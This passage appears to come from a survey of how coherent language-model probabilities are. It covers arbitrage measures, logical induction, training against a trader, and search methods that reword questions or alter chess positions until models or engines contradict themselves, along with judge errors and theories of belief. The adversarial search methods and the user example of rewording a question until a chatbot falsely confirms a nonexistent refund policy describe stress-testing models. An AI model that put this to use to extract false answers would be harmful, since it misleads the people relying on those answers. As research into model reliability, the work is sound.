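Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study what makes forecasts more or less coherent. They gave it the returns of two stocks and asked about each stock separately, then about all 16 combinations of ranges, such as both returns being between 0 and 1. Including the combinations raised the average profit from betting against the model by 0.00244, more than the entire profit against it in the main test.

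Larger sets give a bettor more chances to profit, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Each set contained the four ranges for one stock and four combinations, eight events in all. In the linked sets, the four combinations covered every way the first stock could fall in a particular range, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the other sets, the combinations came from different ranges and no such sum applied. The bettor's profit was higher on the linked sets, by 0.00097 for two stocks and by 0.0021 in a similar test with two days, so the extra incoherence came partly from the logical links.

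For a given set of answers, adding events can raise the arbitrage profit but cannot lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new events. If the new events have no logical connection to the old ones, the profit is the larger of the two separate profits. An exact worst case over 14 events is therefore only a lower bound for any larger set that contains them.

The result also depends on whether the questions are asked together. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in a single prompt, the profit from betting against it fell almost to zero, and the remainder was about what rounding would produce. The model could evidently make these forecasts consistent within one prompt, but it did not do so reliably in separate conversations, which is how different users would ask. Random variation explains little of the inconsistency, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five repetitions,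 and averaging the repetitions helped only modestly.

Other changes to the prompt had less predictable effects. Telling the model how many of the past returns fell in each range lowered the profit, but telling it to count them itself raised the profit considerably. Adding the company's name and a news headline also raised the profit, although a forecaster might find both useful.

The researchers then added remarks that should not affect a forecast, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven remarks increased incoherence, some about tenfold. The largest increases came when the user said they felt optimistic about the stock, or that their gut feeling was "around 70%" without saying which event they meant.

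A slight bias towards 70% could explain an increase of this size. Suppose every answer moves 5% of the way from a coherent forecast towards 70%. The probabilities of the four ranges then add up to 1.09, and a bettor who sells a quarter of a ticket on each makes 0.0225, about ten times the model's usual profit.

All these experiments concern stock returns, and the ones that varied the prompt used only GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar did not test whether the other 14 models would keep their ranking if the prompt changed.

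### Why full coherence is hard to check

The main stock test was easy to compute because its 14 events have only four atoms. Forecasts for four consecutive days have 4⁴, or 256, atoms. The number soon becomes unmanageable for general knowledge, since 100 yes-or-no facts can combine in more than 10³⁰ ways. Finger describes programs that start with a few atoms and add others only when they help, but no known method is fast in every case.

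Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that checking coherence is NP-complete, which means that a solution is quick to verify but may be very hard to find. If k stated probabilities are coherent, some distribution that uses at most k + 1 atoms agrees with all of them, and checking that distribution is quick. Finding it can be hard. When every stated probability is 100%, checking coherence means deciding whether a list of logical formulas can all be true together. This is the satisfiability problem, for which no known method is always fast.

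Checking a few statements at a time to avoid the difficulty can miss an incoherence, as one of Finger's examples illustrates. A doctor believes that a disease appears only in people who have at least two of three genes. In a study, each gene is present in 60% of patients. The doctor's belief is equivalent to being certain, for each of the three pairs of genes, that every patient has at least one gene of the pair. These three certainties and the three figures of 60% make six probabilities.

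These six probabilities are incoherent together, although any five of them are coherent. If every patient has at least two of the genes, the percentages for the three genes must add up to at least 200%, but they add up to only 180%. A bettor who buys a ticket on each gene and sells a ticket on each pair is certain to make at least 0.20 on six tickets, or 0.033 per ticket.

### Logical induction

To avoid every Dutch book, as de Finetti's condition requires, a forecaster also has to know every logical fact. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The claim is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so its only coherent probability is 100% if it is true and 0% if it is false. Someone who has not calculated the digit might sensibly say 10%, but a bettor who has calculated it can then make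 a certain profit.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. They imagine a market that sets a price for every logical sentence each day, while a theorem prover gradually adds to a list of proven sentences. Traders buy and sell at these prices. Each trader must be efficient, meaning it can compute its trades for day n in time polynomial in n.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed a fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. For example, suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, and a trader buys one share every day. Until a proof of the statement appears, the trader risks only what it has paid so far. After that, every new share is worth 1, so the trader gains 0.50 a day forever. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. Its prices may be incoherent on any given day, and efficient traders may make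 some money from it, but only a limited amount.

The researchers proved that a computer program can produce such a market. Each day the program simulates a growing collection of traders, gives each one a limited budget and a small weight, and then looks for prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing. Traders have to adjust their trades gradually as prices change, because otherwise suitable prices might not exist. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price is below 0.50. If a trader bought it at every price below 0.50 and sold it at every other price, the market could not settle on any price.

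The prices of a logical inductor become coherent in the limit. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, their prices can also approach 1 long before the prover reaches the individual proofs. But no computable formula can give, for every provable sentence, the day by which its price will be close to 1, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical".

Their criterion applies to prices over an unlimited period, so one set of forecasts from a language model can neither pass nor fail it. A model that gave the same incoherent answers every day would fail if an efficient trader could identify the contradiction, however small, because the trader could repeat the same bets indefinitely.

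### Traders that can combine only a few bets

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, limits how many statements a trader can bet on at once. The paper is a single-author preprint that no independent expert has reviewed, so its theorems and results need more caution than most of those above.

A trader at level k can bet on at most k statements, and a known rule must connect them. At level 2, a trader can compare a statement with its negation, or compare the answers to one statement in two formats. At level 3, it can compare "A and B" with A and with B. If Incₖ is the largest arbitrage profit available at level k, and Inc is the profit with no such limit, then

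Inc₂ ≤ Inc₃ ≤ … ≤ Inc

because each trader can do everything that the traders below it can. For any fixed k, the time needed to check every permitted group grows only polynomially with the number of statements, although the number of groups can still be large. In the gene example, the profit is zero up to level 5 and 0.033 at level 6, assuming that the list of rules includes the one that connects all six statements.

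Dragonevskiy also offers a theorem about why a model's answers might change with the format of a question. Suppose two authors each wrote half of the training text. One always asserts a claim, the other always denies it, and they tend to write in different styles. A model that predicted this text perfectly would give the claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in the first author's usual style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the second author's, where ρ measures how closely style is tied to author. If ρ is 0.6, the two probabilities are 80% and 20%.

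According to the theorem, a trader can then guarantee a profit of ρ, but this appears to be twice the correct figure. Buying one ticket at 0.20 and selling another at 0.80 makes 0.60 on a total stake of two tickets, while the preprint defines profit with a total stake of at most one. Trading half a ticket each way gives ρ/2, or 0.30. The distance formula gives the same answer, since the nearest single price to 0.20 and 0.80 is 0.50, which is 0.30 from each. Dragonevskiy's own formula for the training experiments correctly divides the gap by two. Despite the mistake, the trader can still guarantee a profit whenever ρ is above zero.

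One objection is that the model has done nothing irrational, because style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy replies that a user's choice between two formats is not evidence about the claim itself, so an assistant should give the same probability in both. That seems right for an assistant, but the theorem covers only a model that has learned to predict text perfectly. Commercial models are trained further, which could make the gap smaller or larger.

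### Profits from negation and changes of format

Dragonevskiy measured profits for four small models on 600 groups of related statements, using yes-or-no questions in Russian, true-or-false questions in English and numbered choices in Russian. Before the experiment, he decided to abandon the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model, and all four medians were below that threshold. He then looked at negation and changes of format separately, leaving out the numbered choices because they gave unreliable answers.

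| Model | Median profit, planned test | Median profit from negation, Russian / English | Mean profit from changing format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.472 / 0.165 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.177 / 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.038 / 0.105 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.052 / 0.117 | 0.070 |

A mean profit of 0.151 corresponds to a gap of about 30 percentage points between the two formats. The preprint's abstract gives 0.15 as the highest profit from negation and format changes, but three of the median profits for negation are higher. The largest, 0.472, is close to the maximum of 0.5, which a model reaches only if it gives a statement and its negation both 0% or both 100%.

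The planned test missed these profits because it took one median over many kinds of statement, including several that the models handled well. When Dragonevskiy sorted the negation and rewording tests by subject, the median profit from betting against Qwen2.5-7B was zero on capital cities but 0.43 on mountain heights and 0.48 on river lengths. He chose these comparisons after seeing the main result, so they are better evidence of where to look for incoherence than of how large it is.

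The way he obtained the probabilities may also have inflated the profits. Andrews and Sarkar asked models to write down a probability, whereas Dragonevskiy calculated it from how likely the model was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no". In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared the two methods on the same questions with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 when they used the first word of the answer, and by 0.122 when the model wrote the probabilities down. The corresponding profits are about 0.15 and 0.06.

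### Training a model against a trader

Dragonevskiy next trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer factual questions, with a penalty equal to the profit that the best level-2 trader could make from its answers. The median profit from negation fell from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four training runs, the model ended up giving uninformative answers from which the trader could not profit. It either gave 50% to everything or gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

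A second experiment added a penalty for the squared error on statements whose truth was known. Eight of its ten runs met the standard for stability that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. He later repeated the training without the trader, to find out how much each penalty had contributed:

| Training | Median profit from negation | Mean profit from changing format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
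| Facts only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and error penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, error penalty and trader | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The error penalty accounts for part of the improvement on negation, but only the trader reduced the profit from changing format. Accuracy on new factual questions was 85% with both penalties and 83% with neither, so the extra coherence did not reduce accuracy.

The benefit carried over only partly to rules not used in training. In the second experiment, answers about chains of comparisons, such as A being taller than B and B taller than C, became more coherent than the original model's. In the first experiment, the profit from "and" statements stayed at about 0.07 after training. With another small model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5, the profit from negation rose from almost zero to 0.005 when "not" was replaced with a new phrase. This suggests that some of the coherence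 depended on the exact wording used in training, although 0.005 is still far below the 0.126 of a version trained without the penalties.

The problem of uninformative answers returned with larger models. One of four Qwen2.5-7B runs collapsed, although a few further runs with different settings did not. Even before this training, Qwen2.5-7B was almost completely certain of most of its answers, so its near-zero median in the planned test may be due more to overconfidence than to good judgement.

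In one experiment, Dragonevskiy replaced the exact calculation of the best bets with a small neural network that had to learn which bets were profitable. It chose among four real Dutch books and four decoys that could not guarantee a profit. The share of its stake on the real ones rose from about 50% to about 75% over training. The model trained against this network became about as coherent as one trained against the exact calculation. But a program had written all the statements from templates, so the network only had to find bets on them and did not have to generate new statements.

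## How far search exceeds sampling, and how much of the excess is real

Searches usually report more violations than fixed test sets, but the search itself is not always the reason. In the stock forecasts, some irrelevant remarks that nobody had searched for made GPT-OSS-120B about ten times as incoherent. To measure how much a search adds, researchers have to compare it with a sample that uses the same system, pool of questions, violation threshold and query budget, and the same check that the consistency rule applies.

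A difference in any of these, including the system's settings, can matter more than the search. Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Stockfish in a mode that evaluates positions with hand-written rules, and found severe violations on 0.4% of one set of positions. When they cut the number of future positions the engine could examine from over a million to 81,000, the share rose to 6.9%.

Their bail experiment shows how much the violation rate depends on what counts as a violation. GPT-3.5-turbo broke the rule that a worse criminal record should never help a suspect in 78 of 1,560 cases (5%). In 68 of those, one of the two decisions was "undecided". In the other ten (0.6% of all cases), the model refused bail on the lighter record and granted it on the worse one.

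The measured error rate also depends on how many answers the model gives. In tests of SECA, the search over rewordings, Llama-3-8B's error rate on the original wordings was 7% with one answer and 56% with 30.

Liang and colleagues kept most of these conditions the same when they compared SECA with the original wordings, but SECA could try up to 270 rewordings before selecting one, and the control used none. The difference between them therefore combines the effect of rewording a question at all with the effect of choosing the rewordings well. A better control would generate 270 rewordings without using the model's answers, select the most damaging one that the judge approved, and then collect 30 answers to it.

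### Turning a chessboard around

The clearest comparison between search and sampling comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays better than any human. It combines a neural network with a program that looks ahead through possible moves. Chess has consistency rules that apply exactly, so nobody has to judge whether two positions are equivalent. However, the engine's mistakes are not direct evidence about language models.

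Leela scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If the chance of a draw stays the same, a difference of 0.5 between two scores means a difference of 25 percentage points in the chance of winning. Fluri and colleagues first tested four rules without an adaptive search, letting Leela examine 400 nodes, or future positions, before each evaluation:

| Change that should leave the expected result the same | Positions tested | Difference above 0.05 | Difference above 0.5 |
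|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move that Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the positions of White and Black | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

The second rule, unlike the other three, is slightly inexact, because a score can become a little more certain as the game nears its end. Large violations were rare but sometimes serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then lowered that chance to 0% after the move.

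Leela became more consistent when given more time to look ahead, but only gradually. Increasing the number of nodes eightfold, from 400 to 3,200, made violations of the recommended-move rule 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the threshold. Differences above 0.25 fell from about one position in 500 to one in 3,300. Random testing therefore needs more positions to find a violation as the engine improves.

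To find violations more efficiently, the researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters its best results. They applied it to the rule about rotating and reflecting boards:

1. Generate 1,000 random positions without pawns, giving both sides the same set of pieces.
2. Score each position by how much Leela's evaluation changes when the board turns through 180 degrees.
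3. Choose parents through contests that favour the highest scores.
4. Pair the parents and swap some pieces between their boards.
5. Make a small random change to each new board, such as moving one piece or replacing a piece on both sides.
6. Repeat for up to 20 generations, then start again with new random positions.

The search stopped after 50,000 positions, and the researchers compared it with 50,000 random positions. They ran it three times with Leela set to 1,600 nodes, the strongest version in this experiment:

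| Size of difference | Random positions | Positions examined by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 15.0% (about 7,500) | about 9% (about 4,500) |
| Above 0.5 | 0.05% (about 25) | 0.2–0.5% (about 100–250) |

The search found between four and ten times as many large violations as random sampling. Fluri and colleagues put the increase at up to nine times and describe the results as stable, although one run found more than twice as many large violations as another. The positions are equivalent by the rules of chess, and Leela's evaluations were almost perfectly repeatable, so the increase is not explained by mismatched positions or random variation, the usual doubts about a search.

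Duplicates could still inflate the count. One of the random changes in step 5 rotates the whole board, and a board rotated by 180 degrees has exactly the same difference between its two evaluations as the original. If the researchers did not remove such copies, the same violation could count more than once. Camburu and colleagues lost about half of their search's successes when they removed duplicates.

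Comparing the largest violation each method found is more reliable, because copies cannot increase that maximum. The second run of the search found a difference greater than 1, larger than any difference among the random positions. The search therefore raised both the lower bound on Leela's worst case and the number of large violations found.

### Why the search found fewer small violations

The search for violations found fewer differences above 0.05 than random sampling did because its score rewards finding large differences rather than many small ones. The search also examines a much less varied set of positions. A population of 1,000 positions that lasts 20 generations uses about 20,000 of the 50,000 positions. Unless some runs stopped early, each search therefore began with only about three random populations, and nearly all the other positions it examined descended from those.

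Random sampling spreads its 50,000 positions over the whole range of possible boards, so it finds small violations wherever they are common. The search concentrates on variants of a few promising boards, and many of those variants may have no violation. For example, Leela's evaluation might reflect a winning sequence in one orientation of a board but not in the other. If the search moves a piece that the sequence depends on, the win disappears and the two evaluations may agree again. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

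Different scoring may also be responsible. The researchers recorded the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections in their general test of boards without pawns, whereas the search used only the 180-degree rotation. If the 15.0% for random positions came from seven chances to find a difference and the search's 9% came from one, the comparison was biased against the search.

The effect could be large enough to reverse the result. If the seven differences were independent, a 15.0% chance that at least one exceeds 0.05 would mean a chance of only about 2.3% for each:

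1 − (1 − 0.023)⁷ ≈ 0.15

The search's 9% would then be a roughly fourfold increase instead of a decrease. In practice, an engine that misjudges one rotation probably misjudges others, so the comparable figure for random positions would lie between 2.3% and 15.0%. Because of the same mismatch, the published figures would also understate the search's advantage on large violations.

The 9% violation rate applies to the boards this search selected, not to Leela in general. A different search would have selected other boards.

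### Rewording the fact that matters most

Fluri and colleagues also showed how information from inside a model can reveal where it is fragile. They tested a classifier that takes a list of the facts of a legal case and predicts whether the case involved a breach of the European Convention on Human Rights. It uses BERT, an earlier kind of language model that analyses text but does not write answers. The classifier was right on about 82% of the test cases.

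The researchers took 500 cases and chose ten facts at random from each, leaving out very short facts and the opening fact, which is much the same in every case. GPT-3.5-turbo reworded each chosen fact in three ways, and the researchers checked by hand that the meaning had stayed the same. Only one fact was changed at a time. The classifier's verdict rarely changed, and when it did, the original prediction had been close to 50%.

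They then reworded only the fact that the classifier had weighted most heavily. The classifier gives each fact an attention weight, which determines how much the fact contributes to its overall representation of the case, so the researchers could identify the most important fact directly from the weights. Rewording that fact reversed 50% of the "no breach" verdicts and 7% of the "breach" verdicts.

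The 50% applies to a minority of cases. The classifier's published accuracy scores imply that it predicted a breach in about three-quarters of the test cases. If the same was true of these 500, the two reversal rates combine to about 18% of all cases:

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 7% ≈ 18%

The researchers chose the fact in a single step and did not use the result of one rewording to write the next, so this is not a search in the full sense. The effect is still large, and the targeted test needed only three rewordings per case, compared with 30 for the random test. We cannot say how many times more reversals the targeted test found, because the researchers published the random results as a graph without a reversal rate.

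The imbalance between 50% and 7% suggests that the rewordings tended to push the classifier towards "breach", possibly because of their style. The classifier was trained on court documents, and the researchers' example for GPT-3.5-turbo replaced "applicant" with "petitioner" and "unemployed" with "without a job". If unfamiliar wording makes the classifier more likely to predict a breach, the reversals share a cause and are not isolated failures that only a careful search could find. They are still contradictions, because the classifier gave opposite verdicts on the same facts.

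### When the judge makes the mistake

The chess and legal experiments had strong checks on whether two inputs were equivalent. The rules of chess guaranteed equivalence in the chess experiment, and the researchers read the rewordings in the legal one. A search that tries hundreds of rewordings for each question usually has to rely on an automatic judge, so it finds the judge's mistakes as well as the model's.

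Suppose a model never contradicts itself. A tester rewords its questions, and 1% of the rewordings change the correct answer but still pass the judge's check. If the tester tries one rewording of each question, the model will appear to contradict itself on 1% of questions. If the tester tries 100 rewordings of each and keeps the worst, these faulty rewordings alone will raise the figure to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

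A judge can therefore be right about most rewordings while a large share of the apparent violations are false. For example, it might approve 1,000 rewordings, of which 980 preserve the question and 20 change it. If the model contradicts itself on 2% of the 980, there are about 20 real violations. If it gives a different answer to half of the other 20, there are also ten false ones. About a third of the apparent violations are then false, even though the judge was right about 98% of the rewordings it approved.

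The share of apparent violations that are false grows as models improve. If a better model contradicts itself on only 0.1% of the good rewordings, there will be about one real violation alongside the same ten false ones, so about 90% of the apparent violations will be false. Fluri and colleagues suggested that as violations become rarer, testers may have to accept less certain consistency rules to find any, and then have people or trustworthy models check the results.

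Liang and colleagues report an equivalence error of 0.00 for SECA's rewordings, but they measured it with the same automatic judge that had already rejected every rewording it classified as different. The zero therefore shows only that SECA followed the judge's decisions, and any mistakes in those decisions would not appear in it. The judge's instructions also included the correct answer to the original question, so it did not have to work out unaided whether each rewording still had the same answer.

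### Correcting SECA's success rates

To check the judge, Liang and colleagues asked two people to decide independently whether pairs of questions were equivalent. One agreed with 77.4% of the judge's approvals (its precision) and the other with 67.7%. Both agreed with all of its rejections.

The researchers do not state the number of pairs, but all their figures fit a sample of 52, of which the judge approved 31 and rejected 21. If that is right, the annotators agreed with 24 and 21 of the 31 approvals. The judge therefore approved some questions that differed but never rejected an equivalent one, so all of its errors were in the direction that helps a search.

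A rough correction multiplies SECA's success rate by the judge's precision. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the 36.86% success rate becomes

36.86% × 0.774 ≈ 29% or 36.86% × 0.677 ≈ 25%

Both figures are still well above the 10.19% for the original wording. The precision would have to be below 28% (10.19 divided by 36.86) to remove the whole difference.

This correction is too harsh in one respect. It treats every question with an invalid rewording as a failed search, although the original wording alone would have produced an error on some of those questions. A fairer version discards the invalid rewording and goes back to the original. If p is the judge's precision, s is the success rate with the search and b is the success rate without it, the corrected rate is

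p × s + (1 − p) × b

The table gives the results of both corrections, with a range that covers the two annotators:

| Model | Original wording | SECA as published | Invalid rewordings count as failures | Invalid rewordings replaced by the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | 37% | 25–29% | 28–31% |
| Llama-3-3B | 48% | 80% | 54–62% | 70–73% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64% | 81% | 55–63% | 76–77% |

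For Llama-3-8B, the harsher correction removes the search's entire advantage, while the fairer one leaves an advantage of 12 to 14 percentage points. The choice of correction matters most for this model because it made errors so often even on the original wording. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the search keeps a clear advantage under both corrections.

All these figures depend on assumptions that the published results cannot confirm. The most important is that the judge was as precise on the successful rewordings as on the pairs that people checked. The researchers do not explain how they chose those pairs, in either the main text or the appendices. The pairs cannot all have been final results of the search, because the sample evidently included rewordings that the judge rejected, and the search discards those.

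If the sample came from ordinary candidates, the correction is probably too small. The final rewordings come from several rounds of selection, which favours those that change the question, and the successful ones are selected again for getting a wrong answer from the model. Each step may increase the share of invalid rewordings.

Other errors would make the correction too large. A search that finds nothing better than the original wording returns the original, which is equivalent to itself. Some rewordings that change the meaning also leave the correct answer the same, as when SECA dropped the word "wild" from a question about the ancestor of maize. A model that answers the reworded question wrongly has still made a factual error, though it has not necessarily contradicted itself.

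The sample was also small. With 31 approvals, the two precision figures are compatible with true values from about 50% to 89%. At 50%, the harsher correction would reduce Qwen-2.5-7B's rate to about 18%, which still exceeds 10.19%. For at least three of the approved pairs, the annotators disagreed about whether the two wordings were the same question. Both corrections also assume that invalid rewordings are equally common for every model and as likely to succeed as valid ones.

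Having people read every successful rewording to check whether the question had changed would avoid most of these assumptions. This is feasible for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose 36.86% represents about 80 of 218 questions. The readers should not see the model's answers, since knowing that the model got a question wrong could affect their judgment.

### Why no single multiplier works

When one experiment provides both figures, we can calculate how many times more violations the search found. Many studies do not publish a suitable pair. For example, Camburu and colleagues did not consider their hand-read scans a proper baseline, and Sharma and colleagues did not ask the original questions repeatedly. The table below uses the chess results and Liang and colleagues' results for nine language models, ordered by error rate on the original wordings.

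For the language models, both columns give the share of questions with at least one error in 30 answers, as a simple average across 16 subjects. The GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 results cover only the first 30% of the questions. None of the figures is corrected for the judge's mistakes.

| System | Without search | With search | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, differences above 0.05 | 15.0% | about 9% | 0.6 | −6 |
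| Leela, differences above 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% | 4–10 | 0.15–0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.3% | 28% | 21 | 26 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.9% | 28% | 15 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 5.0% | 35% | 6.9 | 30 |
| GPT-4 | 5.9% | 34% | 5.7 | 28 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.5% | 33% | 5.0 | 26 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10.5% | 47% | 4.4 | 36 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 23% | 66% | 2.8 | 43 |
| Llama-3-3B | 47% | 81% | 1.7 | 34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 56% | 83% | 1.5 | 27 |

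Among the language models, the ratio falls steadily as the error rate without search rises. Part of this decline is unavoidable because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Llama-3-8B made errors on 56% of questions without search, so no search could raise its rate by more than a factor of 1.8. The difference in percentage points varies much less, from 26 to 43. SECA added 26 points for GPT-4o-mini and 27 for Llama-3-8B, although the ratios were 21 and 1.5.

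The highest ratios are also the least certain, because they divide by very small numbers. GPT-4o-mini's 1.3% is only four or five of the 347 questions. If three more questions had produced an error without rewording, its ratio would have fallen from 21 to about 13. If a study reports only the ratio, a search could look very powerful just because the model rarely made mistakes on the original questions.

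A low starting rate does not guarantee a high ratio. Large violations were far rarer for Leela than errors were for GPT-4o-mini, but the chess search raised their rate at most tenfold. The two experiments differed in their systems, rules, search methods and controls (random positions for the chess search, the original question for SECA). The comparison does not show which of these differences matters most.

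Even within one experiment, with the same models, questions and rewordings, the ratio depends on how many answers to each wording the researchers count. With one answer, Llama-3-8B's error rate rises from 7% to 29%, a ratio of 4.4. With 30 answers, the ratio is 1.5. For Llama-3-3B, the ratio is 5.1 with one answer and 1.7 with 30. A tester who has only the result of a fixed test set therefore cannot estimate what a search would find by multiplying that result by a standard factor.

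## Whether a contradiction found by search counts against belief

Suppose a model names Ravel as the composer of *Boléro* under 99 wordings of the question, and a search then finds a wording under which it names Debussy. One reader concludes that the model does not believe Ravel composed the piece, while another concludes that it does but made a slip. The two readers agree about every answer the model gave, so they must disagree about what a belief requires.

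The first reader is relying on the worst-case argument:

1. If a model believes a claim p, it answers in line with p under every wording that preserves the question's meaning.
2. A search has found such a wording under which the model does not answer in line with p.
3. Therefore the model does not believe p.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 2 can fail, because equivalence judges sometimes approve a rewording that changes the question's meaning, and a single answer can be due to chance. If people have checked the wording and the model names Debussy every time it is given that wording, the argument depends on premise 1.

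Premise 1 implies that the model has no belief about who composed *Boléro*, since it names Ravel under 99 wordings and Debussy under the other. Yet anyone who expects it to say "Ravel" will nearly always be right. A defender of the argument has to explain why that prediction works so well without appealing to a belief about the composer.

### Masked dispositions

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2002) treats believing something as being disposed to do and experience certain things. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will tend to say so when asked, to look there when making tea, and to feel surprised if the shelf is empty. These dispositions hold only when other things are equal. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, even though it won't break if dropped, and philosophers say that the padding masks the disposition. Similarly, a tired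 person can misread a question and give the wrong answer about something they know. If beliefs are dispositions like these, premise 1 is too strong.

A defender of the worst-case argument can reply that a mask has to be something we can identify. We know that padding protects a glass because it also protects other glasses. In the tests of SECA, a model answered 8 to a short, clear rewording, "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" It is much harder to say what masks the model's knowledge there. Yu and colleagues found that rewordings that caused errors were about as long and as grammatically complex as those that did not. If the only reason to call a wording a mask is that the model failed on it, no failure could count against a belief. An appeal to masking is therefore convincing only if it lets us predict which other wordings will cause errors.

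Schwitzgebel's account also allows for cases between believing and not believing. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, he argues that "believe" is vague, and that in some cases we should describe the person's dispositions in more detail instead of attributing or denying the belief. For the model, that might mean reporting that it names Ravel in nearly all wordings but names Debussy when the question mentions French impressionism. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* describes having an attitude as matching a stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects. One mismatch in a hundred would not normally matter by that standard. However, the stereotype for a belief includes conscious experiences such as surprise, and nobody has established whether language models have any, so even a perfectly consistent model might match only part of the stereotype.

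Other philosophers identify a belief with whatever inside the believer causes the pattern of behaviour. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023), a critique of Schwitzgebel, calls these accounts "deep" and Schwitzgebel's "superficial". On a deep account, a contradiction found by search is only indirect evidence about what the model believes, because the model may have stored the right composer and failed to retrieve the name, or it may have stored nothing stable.

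### Framing effects, prefaces and limited consistency

People's answers also change with the wording. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the safer option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When it was described as letting 400 people die, only 22% of a second group did. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently under the other description. Most of them could surely have worked out that saving 200 out of 600 means losing 400, so their choices are poor evidence that they did not believe the two descriptions were equivalent.

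The comparison between people and language models is imperfect. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to make a choice rather than state a fact, and some readers may take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200". People also remember what they have just said, whereas a model has no record of its earlier answers when it starts a new conversation. SECA could therefore try up to 270 rewordings of a question, each on a model with no record of the others. Nobody can test a person this way, so we do not know how often people would contradict themselves under the same search.

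Sometimes it is even reasonable to hold beliefs that cannot all be true. In 1965 the philosopher David Makinson described an author who believes every statement in her book but admits in the preface that it must contain a mistake. If the book makes 300 independent claims and she is 99% sure of each, the chance that all are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. She therefore has good reason to believe each claim and also to believe that at least one is false.

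This paradox is a reasonable defense of a model that contradicts itself somewhere across hundreds of different claims. It is a much weaker defense of a model that names two different composers for the same piece. Makinson's author would not deny one of her own claims just because someone had reworded it. The paradox also doesn't excuse incoherent probabilities, because the author can assign 99% to each claim and 5% to all of them being true together without breaking the laws of probability.

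Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argued that to have beliefs, a finite agent must get rid of some of the inconsistencies that arise among them, but not necessarily all. A stricter requirement would leave nobody with any beliefs, because no known method can quickly check whether a large collection of statements can all be true.

Cherniak's condition does not excuse every contradiction, since comparing two answers to one short question takes very little computation. It suggests that showing the model its conflicting answers side by side, and seeing whether it withdraws one, would be a fairer test than premise 1. Andrews and Sarkar's stock forecasts come close to such a test, since GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared when the model was given all 14 questions at once.

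### The average-case argument

The second reader, who thinks the model made a slip, can appeal to Daniel Dennett's theory of the intentional stance. For Dennett, we attribute beliefs to something by treating it as a rational agent and predicting what it will do, and the attribution is justified if the predictions succeed. This leads to the average-case argument:

1. We are justified in saying that a model believes p if this reliably predicts its behaviour in the relevant circumstances.
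2. A high consistency rate on questions about p shows that it does.
3. Therefore a high consistency rate justifies saying that the model believes p.

Premise 2 is the problem here, because the test questions may not resemble the relevant circumstances. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives an example from research on probes, small programs meant to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. One team's probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. That set contained no negations, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The original score was accurate for the original sentences but was weak evidence of how the probes would do on others.

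A high consistency rate can also depend on familiar phrasing. Suppose a model is consistent on 99.5% of questions in forms that were common in its training text and on 80% of questions in other forms. If 90% of the questions in a test set are in familiar forms, the model's consistency rate would be about 97.6%. If only half of users' questions were in familiar forms, the rate would be about 90%, and users would see about four times as many contradictions as the test set suggests.

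Some users also choose their questions strategically. A customer who wants a chatbot to confirm a refund policy that does not exist can keep rewording the question in new conversations and save the one answer that confirms it. If each wording independently has a 2% chance of producing that answer, 50 attempts will produce it at least once about 64% of the time. Predicting that the model will state the real policy is right for 98% of individual answers, but it is an unreliable way to predict whether this customer will get the false confirmation.

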